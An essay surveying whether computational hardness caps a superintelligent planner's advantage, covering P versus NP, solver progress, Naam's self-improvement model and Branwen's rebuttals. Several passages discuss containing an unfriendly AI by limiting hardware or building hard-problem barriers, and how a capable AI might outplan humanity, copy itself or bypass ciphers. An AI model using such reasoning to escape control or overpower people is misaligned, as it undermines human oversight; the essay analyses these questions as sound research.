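# Returns to smarter algorithms on hard combinatorial problems as evidence about superintelligent planning

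## Hard problems, solvers and the question about superintelligence

Combinatorial problems involve finding the best arrangement among a finite but usually enormous number of possibilities, such as the order in which a van visits its customers, which nurses work each night, or which jobs go on each machine. Much of what people call planning consists of such problems. Computer scientists have good reason to think that many of them are hard, meaning that no method solves every case quickly. This has led to disagreement about how much a superintelligent planner could achieve, meaning an AI that chooses long sequences of actions far better than any person or organisation. Its plans might be much better than ours, or the hardness of the problems might limit its advantage, so that a vastly more capable mind produces only a slightly tighter schedule.

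Richardson, in *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, argues that hard problems turn up in tasks as ordinary as seating wedding guests, and that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The argument from hardness needs a chain of premises, and Branwen thinks most of them are questionable or false. Some evidence comes from solvers, which are general programs that take any case of a given problem and search for its answer. Programmers have been improving solvers for decades, and that history gives some idea of how much extra cleverness helps when a problem is hard.

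### Three problems

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula consists of clauses, each an "or" of variables or their negations, and every clause must be true. For example, suppose a committee has three possible members, and Ann or Bo must attend, Cy must attend if Ann does, and Bo and Cy cannot both attend. As clauses, these rules are (A or B), (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Choosing Ann and Cy without Bo satisfies all three, so the formula is satisfiable. A particular case of a problem, such as this formula, is called an instance. In 3-SAT, the version theorists use as their standard test bed, each clause has at most three variables or negated variables.

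The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. Suppose a driver lives on a straight road, with a bank 2 km to the east, a clinic 8 km to the east and a market 3 km to the west. Always driving to the nearest place not yet visited gives the order bank, market, clinic, home, which is 26 km. The order bank, clinic, market, home is 22 km. The better tour is easy to see with four points on a line, but the nearest-place rule goes wrong in the same way on maps where no one can see the better tour.

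Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) means optimising a linear goal under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Say a suitcase may weigh 10 kg. Boots weigh 6 kg and are worth 10 points to the traveller, a coat weighs 5 kg and is worth 8, and a camera weighs 5 kg and is worth 7. Writing 1 for an item packed and 0 for an item left behind, the task is to maximise 10x + 8y + 7z while keeping 6x + 5y + 5z at or below 10. If the traveller could cut things up, the boots and four fifths of the coat would score 16.4, and computers find fractional answers like this one fast. With whole items the best score is 15, from the coat and the camera, and the boots stay at home. The fractional answer still has a use. No packing can beat 16.4, so a traveller with a score of 15 in hand knows that at most 1.4 points are missing, without looking at any other packing. ("Mixed" refers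 to problems where other variables, such as litres of fuel, may stay fractional.)

### P, NP and NP-hardness

In the technical sense, hardness concerns how fast a method's running time grows with n, the number of variables, cities or items in an instance. A method is polynomial if its running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n^3, and exponential if it grows like 2^n. Doubling n makes the n^3 method take eight times as long, while adding a single variable doubles the time of the 2^n method. Exponential growth arises naturally in these problems. Each item is either in the suitcase or out of it, so there are 2^n ways to pack n items. The number of possible orders for a list of errands grows even faster, from 3.6 million for ten errands to 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

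P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a method for finding the group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. SAT is also in NP, and so is the question of whether the driver has a tour under 25 km, because the 22 km tour is the evidence. It is harder to certify that 22 km is the shortest possible, because no single tour shows that all the others are at least as long.

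A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. This works through reductions, which translate an instance of one problem into an instance of another. SAT, TSP and MILP are all NP-hard. According to Fortnow, such translations connect tens of thousands of problems, so either all of them have a fast algorithm or none does.

The P versus NP question is which of the two holds, and it was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow's post appeared. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that no polynomial method exists for any NP-hard problem. They quote the theorist Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof "is not far", while Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or from machines.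 Late in November 2026, AI models proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that result, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials and does not settle P versus NP.

### All instances and the instance somebody has

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness, so it concerns only the most difficult instances of each size. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method for SAT fails on some formulas, but the formula an engineer needs to solve may not be one of them. The theory doesn't classify any single instance as hard or easy, because "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as instance size increases without limit.

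A formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 possible assignments, a number with 302 digits. But if the variables fall into 100 groups of ten and no clause links one group to another, a program can solve each group separately by trying its 1,024 assignments, for a total of 102,400. Regularities that let an algorithm skip most of the possibilities are called structure. Real formulas rarely split this neatly, but the way clauses connect the variables can still make a 1,000-variable instance trivial or hopeless to solve.

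Fortnow concludes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Conversely, a proof that P = NP might make no difference to practical problems such as scheduling, because a polynomial algorithm can still be too slow to use. One that took n^100 steps would need more than 10^30 of them even at n = 2.

### How far a budget of steps reaches

Worst-case growth rates do matter where an instance offers no structure to exploit, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a method needs c^n steps on an instance of size n, for some base c greater than 1, and the planner can afford B steps. The largest instance within reach satisfies c^n = B, so

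n = log B / log c.

Multiplying compute by S raises the budget from B to S × B. The reachable size depends on the logarithm of the budget, so it rises by log S / log c, whatever the value of B.

The table gives the largest whole n that fits within a budget of 10^18 steps, and the largest that fits within a budget a thousand times larger. A processor running a billion steps a second would take about 32 years to use up the smaller budget.

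| Steps needed | Example | Size reached with 10^18 steps | Size reached with 10^21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n! | trying every order of n errands | 19 | 21 |
| 2^n | trying every assignment of n variables in SAT | 59 | 69 |
| 2^(n/2) | best known method for Subset Sum | 119 | 139 |
| 1.307^n | best guarantee for 3-SAT at realistic sizes | 154 | 180 |
| n^3 | a polynomial method | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

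Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a target. Its rate comes from *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow's Computational Complexity, 2026). Every row leaves out smaller factors, which would lower the sizes somewhat.

A thousandfold more compute therefore adds 10 variables at 2^n and 26 at 1.307^n, but multiplies the reachable size by 10 at n^3. A better algorithm can lower c, which hardware cannot change. Lowering c from 2 to 1.307 multiplies the reachable size by about 2.6 at any compute budget. Reaching 154 variables with exhaustive search by hardware alone would take about 2 × 10^46 steps, or 10^28 times the original budget.

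Not all software improvements change c. If a programmer rewrites the same search so that each step takes a thousandth of the time, the gain is the same 26 variables as from a machine a thousand times faster. The two kinds of improvement can be distinguished by timing the search at several problem sizes. The speedup from the rewrite is a thousandfold at every size, while the speedup from moving from 2^n to 1.307^n grows with size, from about 350,000 times at 30 variables to about 80 billion times at 59.

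The base 1.307 comes from an algorithm called PPSZ, after its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) describes how it works. The program goes through the variables in random order. If a small set of clauses already implies the next variable's value, the program sets that value; otherwise it guesses at random. When a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, the clauses settle each variable with a probability of at least 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.614, if the program can examine enough clauses at a time. The program then has to guess about 0.386n of the n variables. Every guess must be right, so each variable settled by inference halves the number of runs needed. One run succeeds with a probability of about 2^(−0.386n), so the program needs about 2^(0.386n) runs, which is 1.307^n.

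Progress on this base has been slow. According to *Breaking the PPSZ Barrier for Unique 3-SAT* (Hertli, 2013), the guarantee for 3-SAT in general stood at 1.364^n in 1998. The base fell to 1.334 with a random-walk method soon afterwards, to 1.324 in 2004, and to 1.308 with *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011), which proved that the PPSZ bound for formulas with a single solution holds for all formulas. Jiang and Cai's result of July 2026 is 1.307031578, a change in the seventh decimal place, and variants of the algorithm with a lower base improve on it by too little to affect the table. With 10^18 steps, lowering the base from 1.364 to 1.307 raises the guaranteed limit from 133 variables to 154. At the 1998 rate, 154 variables would have taken nearly 600 times as many steps. Part of this gain came from better analysis of an unchanged algorithm, which Jiang and Cai proved to be slightly faster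 than previously shown.

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, so no fixed c is the best possible for 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer, so the arithmetic above still holds for inputs of practical size.

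The best guaranteed running time for TSP is roughly 2^n, according to Fortnow, which would put the limit at 59 cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have solved real instances with as many as 85,900. The table shows what a planner can count on when the instance is as hard as possible, and the TSP instances that people bring to a solver are evidently easier than that.

### Three kinds of return to cleverness

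People who argue about smarter planners often conflate different gains, such as solving the same problem faster and solving larger ones. The same improvement can be large by the first measure and small by the second. If a delivery firm's overnight planning run takes eight hours, a solver a thousand times faster finishes it in 29 seconds. But if the firm's problem had no structure and its solver needed 2^n steps for n stops, that speed-up would only raise the number of stops it could plan for overnight from 59 to 69.

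The firm cares about outcomes such as fuel use, late parcels and customers kept. The size of the gain depends on how good the old plans were. If the old route was within 1 per cent of the shortest possible, even perfect planning saves at most 1 per cent of the mileage. But a planner that needs 29 seconds can also replan when a road closes at noon, which was impossible when a run took eight hours, and that may be worth far more than the saving in mileage. A gain in speed can therefore be worth almost nothing or a great deal, and the firm cannot work out which from the solver's timings alone.

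In Branwen's reconstruction, the argument that hardness limits a superintelligent planner has two separate premises: that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems, and that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward. Either premise could be false even if the other is true. The argument from solver progress has a similar gap, because it holds only if very large gains in speed lead to better results in the world.

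## The view that hardness caps a superhuman planner's advantage

The argument dates back to at least August 2005, when members of SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human AI, debated how to keep an unfriendly AI harmless. Phil Goetz proposed limiting its hardware. Goetz wrote that more intelligent thinking comes from extra layers of abstraction or extra knowledge, and that with either one, the computation needed for reasoning grows exponentially with the number of things to reason about. Goetz concluded that an AI with a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power would never outthink people, or would do so only very slowly. Chris Paget objected that the human brain may use less than 1 per cent of its theoretical capacity, so a well-optimised program might manage on far less hardware.

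In *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, Särelä (2005) replied to Paget that optimising a program helps only so far if the problems it must solve have no fast solution, and that many interesting problems are NP-hard. Särelä argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would not have "a philosopher's stone to calculate things faster than things can be calculated". Särelä allowed two exceptions. The AGI might be the first to discover that P = NP, or the problems that matter might have good approximate solutions, in which case taking away its computers would hardly limit it.

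The same email applied the idea to self-improvement, disputing some people's expectation that an AI would design faster chips for itself and so halve the time each new generation took. If the first took two years, the next would take one, then six months, and the whole endless series would fit inside four years. Särelä pointed out that each generation of chips had needed more computer time and many more engineers than the one before. If each design takes twice as much work as the last and the designer runs twice as fast, each generation still takes two years, and hardware keeps improving at a steady exponential rate, much as it already did.

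### Naam's model of a mind designing minds

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist, developed this point in two 2014 essays, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* and then the more mathematical *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. Naam accepts that smarter-than-human AI is possible but argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and leaves humanity behind within days or weeks. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist Dvorsky, Naam described NP-hard problems as ones where "exponentially more computing power gets you something like linear progress".

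Naam's main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows as N^2. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's analogy that if designing intelligence is an N^2 problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a new AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

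The figure assumes that a designer of intelligence L does L units of design work in a fixed period, and that a mind of intelligence N takes N^2 units to design. The most intelligent mind it can design in that period therefore has N = √L. A designer of intelligence 2 can design a mind of intelligence 1.41, about 70 per cent of its own. That mind could design one of intelligence 1.19, and each later mind would be closer to 1.

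Under this rule, a team of level 1 could design only a mind of level 1, so the rule can't explain where the level-2 AI came from. The second essay defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Creating level 2 takes 2^2 = 4 units on the N^2 scale, so a designer of level 1 must be able to supply 4 units, and a designer of level L can supply 4L. The rule becomes N = 2√L. The table compares the two rules with a case in which difficulty rises only in proportion to N.

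| Rule | Successive levels | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| N = √L, starting with the level-2 AI | 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 | 1 |
| N = 2√L, starting with the human team | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| N = 2L, starting with the human team | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |

With the second essay's starting point, the level-2 AI designs a successor 41 per cent better than itself. Later improvements still shrink towards zero, which supports Naam's claim that capability does not grow without limit. But the AIs level off at four times the level of the whole team that built the first one, and a planner with that advantage over a large research organisation would be formidable. The model is therefore much better evidence against a runaway than against a large lead.

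Even the ceiling assumes that every designer has the same amount of time and the same computers. If the designer in the rule N = √L works for T periods, so that N^2 = L × T, it can double its own level in 4L periods. Going from 1 to 2 takes 4 periods, from 2 to 4 takes 8, and from 4 to 8 takes 16, so intelligence rises linearly, slowly but without limit. If each generation also had twice the hardware of the one before, every doubling would take 4 periods and growth would be exponential. Naam noted that the curves in the second essay, calculated by a reader named Paul Baumbart, left out general improvements in hardware. Branwen objects that a capable AI would also acquire more computers.

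William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, accepted Naam's conclusion about speed but did not find it reassuring. He imagined an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. At 12 hours of training and testing per idea, one round takes 1.4 years, so there is no overnight takeoff. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs about 100 computers ten years later and only one ten years after that. By then there could be a civilisation of such AIs, though none would be better at NP-hard problems than the first.

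Naam's conclusion also depends on how he measures intelligence. Suppose a designer of level L can do L^a units of work, and a mind of level N takes N^b units to design. The reachable level then grows as L^(a/b), so self-improvement fades if b is larger than a and accelerates if a is larger than b. Defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research sets a at 1. Naam took b = 2 from chemistry, where N is the size of the simulated system rather than a level of intelligence. A problem that takes N^2 steps is also polynomial, so the 70 per cent figure does not depend on NP-hardness. Naam did think it "not at all unlikely" that raising intelligence is exponentially difficult, like finding exact answers to the travelling salesman problem, but gave no measurement. *Computation complexity of AGI design* makes a similar guess more formally, treating AGI design as a search for the program that scores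 highest on some measure of intelligence and conjecturing that the search takes time exponential in the program's length.

### Hard problems as a wall around any mind

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, used hardness to reassure people about their jobs. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, he observed that NASA has far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human "computers" in the 1960s, although the machines have become a billion times more capable. He argued that many economically important problems are hard even for the best computers, so at least for now, people who can push that boundary forward "need never fear for lack of work". This doesn't follow from the hardness theorems, which apply to people and machines alike and so give no reason to expect people to be the ones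 pushing the boundary. AI models, for example, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Andrew Keenan Richardson's 2025 post, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, is more careful because it concedes at the outset that good-enough answers often take little computation. But the work needed can grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises. Richardson sees the same pattern in AI models that reason before answering. Their answers improve with more thinking, but each further step of improvement multiplies the computation required, so a user soon runs out of money. A college registrar trying to timetable every class without a clash may not even know whether a solution exists.

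Some of Richardson's examples are too small to show that hardness caps a superhuman planner's advantage. In one, a driver with eight errands has a three-hour route and wonders whether a shorter one exists. Eight errands have 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. A commenter also pointed out that a language model doesn't need to reason through a packing problem when it can recognise the type of problem and call a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Richardson agrees with most of Branwen's essay and calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances".

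Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, takes a much firmer position. Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research group in 2013, objects to reasoning about superintelligence because "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Adams stresses that hardness does have a definition, and a very general one. Results about it hold for any machine that works on the principles of present computers, and they concern the problem itself, so they cover every algorithm that any mind could devise. Adams writes that "there are no gods, even in the pure land of bits" in reply to people who worry about superintelligence, who usually grant it godlike powers of computation and argue only about whether it could act on the physical world.

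Adams reasons from cryptography, where a good cipher forces every attacker, however clever, to solve the same hard problem. Adams suggests building similar obstacles around AI, and expects that naturally occurring hard problems would limit it even if nobody built any.

Cryptographers choose their problems so that almost every randomly generated key is hard to break. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that typical cases are hard, which weakens the comparison with ciphers, and practical problems such as a port's loading schedule aren't designed to be hard to solve. Adams's complaint about the word "intelligence" is a problem for both sides, because if nobody can define a unit of intelligence, complexity theory can't show that an extra unit would be worth little. Adams ends with a more modest demand, that anyone proposing extreme measures against AI, such as bans on whole branches of research, should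 have an argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

### The argument premise by premise

Branwen set out the reasoning that these writers share as a chain. Its central steps are:

1. The important tasks facing a planner are NP-hard.
2. NP-hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best possible planner therefore handles only slightly larger cases than a good one.
4. Handling slightly larger cases brings only slightly better results.

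The travelling salesman problem is provably NP-hard, but a given firm or army may not face it in its general form, and special cases are often easy. If all the stops lie along one straight road, for example, the shortest round trip goes to one end, then to the other, then home, however many stops there are. Establishing that important tasks are NP-hard requires checking that they have the features that make the general problem hard.

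The claim about small sizes relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but the conjecture doesn't imply it. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time methods, which leaves room for running times that grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, if true, would close that gap for 3-SAT. Neither conjecture gives a number of cities or variables beyond which real instances become hopeless, so that number has to come from experience with solvers.

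The argument that a superhuman planner would have only a small advantage because it could solve only small instances rests partly on arithmetic. If a method takes 2^n steps for n variables, a thousand times more computing power adds only about ten variables. But this assumes that both planners use the same method. A superintelligent planner would presumably have better methods, and it is an open theoretical question how much better they could be on the instances that arise in practice.

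The cap has some empirical support. *Summary*, a forum post on doubts about runaway AI, cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Over the fifty years to 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times, but weather forecasts did not improve by anything like that factor. This is evidence of diminishing returns to hardware, but much weaker evidence about returns to better algorithms. The significance of a linear gain also depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds.

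No theorem connects the size of a solved problem to the value of its solution, so that relationship has to be worked out case by case. Branwen's version of the argument also assumes that small advantages don't accumulate over time and that many AIs together add up to little. These assumptions have to be tested case by case too.

Code-breaking fits the argument most closely. Nearly every key is hard to break, a nearly correct key is usually worthless, and if attackers learn to break keys ten bits longer, defenders can add twenty bits. Planning a delivery route has none of these features. An almost-shortest route is almost as good as the shortest, and no opponent is adding customers to make the problem harder.

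### Two different arguments about impossibility

People sometimes cite stronger results in support of the cap, although they concern other questions. One is about computability, meaning whether a program can solve a problem at all, given unlimited time. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Theorists rank unsolvable problems like this one in a ladder called the arithmetical hierarchy. On one line of argument, human-level intelligence reaches at most the class Σ2, near the bottom of the ladder, and that class already contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function. Exponentially growing hardware could then never lift a machine above the human level. Whatever the merits of that as a theory of minds, it has no bearing on timetables or routes. These have finitely many arrangements, so a program can always find the best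 one eventually, and the dispute about planners is over how long it takes. (*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a further claim, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems involved.)

The other result concerns building an AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw unlimited perfect examples of situations paired with human behaviour. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves appropriately more often than chance. The margin can be small: at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of a situation's description and d is fixed. The engineer need only succeed with a probability of the same order.

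The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the theorist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1. The promise is that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this a few times. She could then tell which case holds by checking whether the best program beats chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy", far from human behaviour however impressive it seems.

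Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof, which requires a learning method that works on any source of examples from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. If pictures replaced behaviour, the same proof would imply that learning to sort bright images from dark ones is intractable, when in fact it is trivial. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would probably also have to account for the built-in assumptions that make some learning methods suit some kinds of data. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is easy to learn. Even a sound proof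 would not affect the argument that hardness caps a superhuman planner's advantage, since that argument starts by assuming that such a planner exists.

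## The view that hardness is no bar

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen disputes nearly every step of the argument that computational hardness limits what a superhuman planner can do, and treats each objection as enough to defeat the argument on its own. This is fair, because the argument is a chain of premises and its conclusion no longer follows if one of them fails. But the objections need different kinds of evidence. The history of solvers is evidence about whether practical instances are as hard as the theorems allow, but it is little help in judging whether small advantages decide contests or what happens when people can copy a good planner a million times.

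### Easier versions of hard problems

NP-hardness concerns methods that handle every instance and always return an exact answer. A planner can often do without generality, exactness or both. Sorting, which is not NP-hard, shows what giving up generality can achieve. A program that can only compare items two at a time may need nearly 20 million comparisons to sort a million exam scripts by mark. If the marks run from 0 to 100, the program can put each script onto one of 101 piles, which takes a million steps. The theorem that sets the minimum number of comparisons is still true, but it doesn't limit this program, which never compares two scripts.

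Accepting approximate solutions also helps. Branwen cites a travelling salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities that researchers had brought within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length by 2007. On a 10,000 km journey, that would add less than 5 km. Randomised methods, which Branwen also lists, probably help less. Aaronson (2017) explains in the survey *P ?= NP* that theorists expect that randomness makes no additional problems solvable in polynomial time.

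Branwen's most relevant example is a 2012 paper by Rintanen, who translated standard planning benchmarks into SAT. One of them, about satellites, had 989,250 possible actions and became a formula with nearly 20 million variables. Rintanen's program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. The number of variables was a poor guide to difficulty. But the lack of backtracking also means that the search involved nothing hard, and Rintanen described such sizes as extreme cases.

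A planner can also change the problem. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots can track their position without seeing as well as people do. Branwen gives a longer example from the Snowden leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency rarely needed to solve the mathematical problem behind a cipher, because it could intercept computers in the post, steal keys or plant weaknesses in software. Similarly, a commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 blog post, expects some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that those ciphers would protect anyone whose computer it could take apart.

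This reply would hold even if solvers had never improved. But it requires an easier route to exist, and that route may be expensive. For example, an airline can make its schedule easier to plan by keeping spare aircraft, but it then has to pay for them.

### Faster computers and more copies

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, which are speed ratios that stay the same at every problem size. Two planners' running times can grow at the same rate while one planner runs thousands of times faster because it has better code, specialised chips or more machines. Branwen argues that this could let the faster planner handle inputs several times larger, which is more than a slight advantage.

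That is true for polynomial-time methods, but if a method takes 2^n steps, a thousandfold speed-up lets it handle only ten more variables. This objection therefore depends on the previous one, because extra speed makes much larger problems solvable only if the instances have enough structure to keep the growth rate low.

The same arithmetic applies to growth in computing over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that better hardware, higher spending and more efficient AI algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to add 33 variables to an exhaustive search over 2^n assignments. Splitting the search among a million copies of an AI would add 20.

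Copies are more useful when there are many separate tasks. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so each copy of an experienced planner starts with all of the original's experience. Branwen writes that a human Go champion takes at least 15 years to train and emerges from millions of children who learn the game, whereas a second AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, requires only another computer. Copying is also a problem for Naam's model, in which an AI's successor is less intelligent than the AI, because the AI could duplicate itself instead.

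Even without progress in solvers, copying a planner multiplies whatever advantage it already has. If a copy at each depot cuts fuel use by 1 per cent, the whole firm uses 1 per cent less. The gain is much larger where good planners are scarce and most planning is done badly or not at all.

### When a small edge is enough

The argument for a cap also depends on slightly better solutions bringing only slightly greater rewards. Branwen offers shipping as a counterexample, because shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If a company spends 97 of every 100 dollars it takes in, and better planning cuts its costs by 1.5 per cent, its profit rises by nearly half, from 3 dollars to about 4.46. The company keeps that gain only until its rivals plan equally well and competition forces prices down.

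Small differences matter even more in contests. Branwen cites a 2021 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of win probability with each move. At that rate, a player who starts even against an opponent who makes no mistakes has almost no chance of winning after about 40 moves.

Branwen's main example of advantages building up is a chess match. The Elo rating system predicts a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the expected score is

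E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the chess engine Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. If that is its chance of winning each game, and the games are independent, Komodo loses a best-of-five match only by losing at least three games. The probability of that is

10 × 0.06^3 × 0.94^2 + 5 × 0.06^4 × 0.94 + 0.06^5 ≈ 0.002,

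so it wins about 99.8 per cent of matches.

Komodo could have an expected score of 0.94 by winning 88 per cent of games and drawing the other 12 per cent, rather than by winning 94 per cent and losing the rest. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if every game were a draw, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Reading the score as a win probability therefore understates Komodo's advantage in this case.

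A gap of 476 points is hardly a small edge, though. The table applies the same calculation to smaller gaps, again ignoring draws.

| Rating gap | Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| 35 points | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 476 points | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

A much stronger player is almost certain to win a five-game match, but a slightly stronger one needs dozens or hundreds of games to be that sure of winning. The games also have to be fairly independent. If an opponent finds a weakness they can exploit every time, playing more games won't offset it.

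Many planning problems have no opponent. A delivery firm that makes each of its routes 1 per cent shorter drives 1 per cent less over the year, so the savings add up without compounding. They compound if the firm can reinvest them at a good return. An investor who earns an extra 1 per cent a year ends up with about a third more money after 30 years.

Outcomes can also reach a ceiling. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved. Programs can already play it perfectly, so no amount of intelligence would improve their play.

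A large enough head start can cancel out superior skill. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports an experiment in which an amateur played ten games against Stockfish, one of the best chess engines, which played without its queen. The amateur played safely, exchanged pieces whenever possible, and lost only one game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that starting without a queen is about eight times as large a handicap as starting without the pawn in front of the king's bishop.

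But how large a head start people need depends on the engine and the time available. Leela Chess Zero, an engine with versions trained for handicap games, has also played fast online games in which it started without its queen and its human opponents started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, and they often failed to win endgames while still about a piece ahead. Even one extra second per move helped them a great deal. An advantage in planning may therefore matter most when the other side has to respond quickly.

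Branwen also points out that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. He thinks each added neuron probably brought diminishing returns, yet humans took over the planet. Enormous consequences are therefore possible despite diminishing returns in one quantity. But the comparison is weak evidence about planners, because humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and it doesn't isolate the effect of better planning.

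### Imperfect heuristics on both sides

Since hardness plausibly limits human brains as much as computers, Aaronson concludes that robots trying to defeat humanity would not need to solve NP problems in general. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but is not guaranteed to.

This means the cap argument has to show that hardness keeps a machine from beating people, not just from finding the optimum. Suppose the cheapest possible schedule for a factory costs 100, the one its managers use costs 130, and a machine finds one that costs 105. Hardness may explain why the machine can't reach 100, but not why it should do no better than the managers, and the factory's owners care about the 25 they would save.

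Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, anticipated part of this reply in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He grants that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI uses heuristics to get past them. But he argues that heuristics have fundamental limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers will be unable to solve some classes of problem. Yampolskiy replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving everything, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Both can be right, so the dispute is about how many of the problems that matter belong to Walsh's classes, and neither of them gives a number.

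Genewein and colleagues take a similar position but pay more attention to what theory can predict. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They accept that complexity limits apply to such a system. For example, it could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an impossibly large tree of positions. But engines play extremely well with a tiny fraction of that computation, so the limit hardly matters for winning games. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that negative results from complexity theory, although exactly true, "may be quite vacuous" in practice.

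A useful negative result would have to identify problems that are hard both to solve exactly and to approximate well. Genewein and colleagues write that theorists understand hardness of approximation much less well than exact hardness. But Aaronson describes theorems showing that, for many NP problems, even getting within a reasonable factor of the best answer is intractable unless P = NP.

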